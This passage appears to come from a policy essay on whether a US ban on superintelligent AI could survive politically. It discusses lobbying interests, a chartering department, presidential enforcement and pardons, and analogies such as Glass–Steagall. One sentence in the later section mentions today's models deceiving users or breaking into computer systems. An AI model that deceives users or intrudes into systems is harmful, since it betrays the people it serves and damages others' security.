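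Some businesses would gain from keeping the ban. A law firm, a software company or a maker of specialized medical AI might lose its customers to a superintelligent system, and companies that audit chartered developers would have steady work. Workers whose jobs depend on AI staying below human ability would also benefit, but they may not know it, and Mancur Olson's theory suggests that few of them would campaign. Paying AI researchers to move into other fields would do more than these groups could to break up the interests that opposed the ban, because a laboratory that lost its best staff could not restart quickly after a repeal.

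The Department of Artificial Intelligence would probably defend its own budget. But its staff would spend most of their time judging applications for charters, and its officials would hear constantly from companies that wanted them approved. American drug companies have paid fees to help fund reviews of new medicines since 1992, and they support renewing the fees because they want quick decisions. Similar fees could give AI companies a reason to keep the new department well staffed, but mainly in the offices that grant charters.

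A government department can also remain in law but lose the ability to do its job. Ronald Reagan promised to abolish the Department of Education but could not persuade Congress to do it. In 2025, Donald Trump cut its staff by about half without a new law.

### How a change of president would matter

The Sanders–Casar bill avoids one weakness of the EU's AI Act. The Act set dates for duties to begin, so a lack of preparation became a reason to postpone them. Under the bill, development stops first, and a lack of preparation prolongs the pause.

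That protection would be stronger if only Congress could end the pause. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, described the plan Sanders announced on 3 September as giving only Congress that power. But in Cappelletti's account of the bill released later that month, the new department sets the rules, so a friendly president could end the pause without Congress.

The permanent ban has no such end condition, but it would still need a president willing to enforce it. If each presidential election had a one-in-four chance of producing a president who would not, the chance of unbroken enforcement through five elections would be only 24% (0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24). Developers might still hold back under a president who did not enforce the ban, because the next one could usually prosecute them for crimes committed in the previous five years. But a president could remove that fear by pardoning their executives.

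A treaty would help because a president who neglected the ban would face consequences abroad. If American companies resumed work, China would have a reason to do the same, and even a president who disliked the ban might want to avoid that.

### If years pass without a disaster

Most voters would be unable to tell a ban that worked from one that was never needed. Opponents could also name people the ban had hurt, such as patients with a disease that a superintelligent system might have cured.

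Something similar happened to the Glass–Steagall Act of 1933, which separated ordinary banking from most dealing in securities after thousands of banks had failed. As memories of the failures faded, the Federal Reserve reinterpreted the law. In 1987 it let certain bank affiliates earn up to 5% of their revenue from securities business that banks could not do, and by 1996 it had raised the limit to 25%. Congress repealed the main restrictions in 1999. Securities firms had once valued the law because it kept banks out of their market, but many later wanted to merge with banks.

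Glass–Steagall nevertheless lasted more than half a century, and a superintelligence ban might hold public attention better than a banking law. Today's AI would remain in use, so people would still see models deceive their users or break into computer systems. Such incidents would remind voters why the ban existed, unless companies persuaded them that these were ordinary faults.

### If investors and companies adapt

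Opposition to a ban could also fade once it was enacted. Investors would take most of their losses early, perhaps before the ban became law, much as AI shares fell in November before the new Congress had met. After that, officials would no longer have to fear that the ban would cause a crash. Anyone who bought shares after the ban would have paid a price that already reflected it, so they would lose nothing if it stayed in place.

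But the new shareholders would profit from repeal. If a ban had halved a company's value, repeal could double it. The new shareholders might lobby less hard for that gain than the old owners had against the loss, though the company's executives would still know how much repeal was worth.

Companies are more likely to defend a rule after spending money to comply with it. In 2018 American power companies asked the government to keep limits on mercury pollution that parts of the industry had fought in court, because they had already spent more than $18 billion to meet the limits. A pure prohibition requires no such spending, because a company complies by doing nothing. The charter system could require it, if developers had to pay for secure buildings and permanent monitoring that a competitor would not need after repeal.

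Governments can also pay an industry to do work that the restriction allows. After the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, it spent billions of dollars a year on computer simulations and experiments to check that its warheads still worked. Weapons laboratories that had once argued for more tests gained a large program meant to make testing unnecessary. Congress could similarly give AI laboratories long contracts to make permitted systems safer and more useful, on the condition that the funding would end if the ban were lifted.
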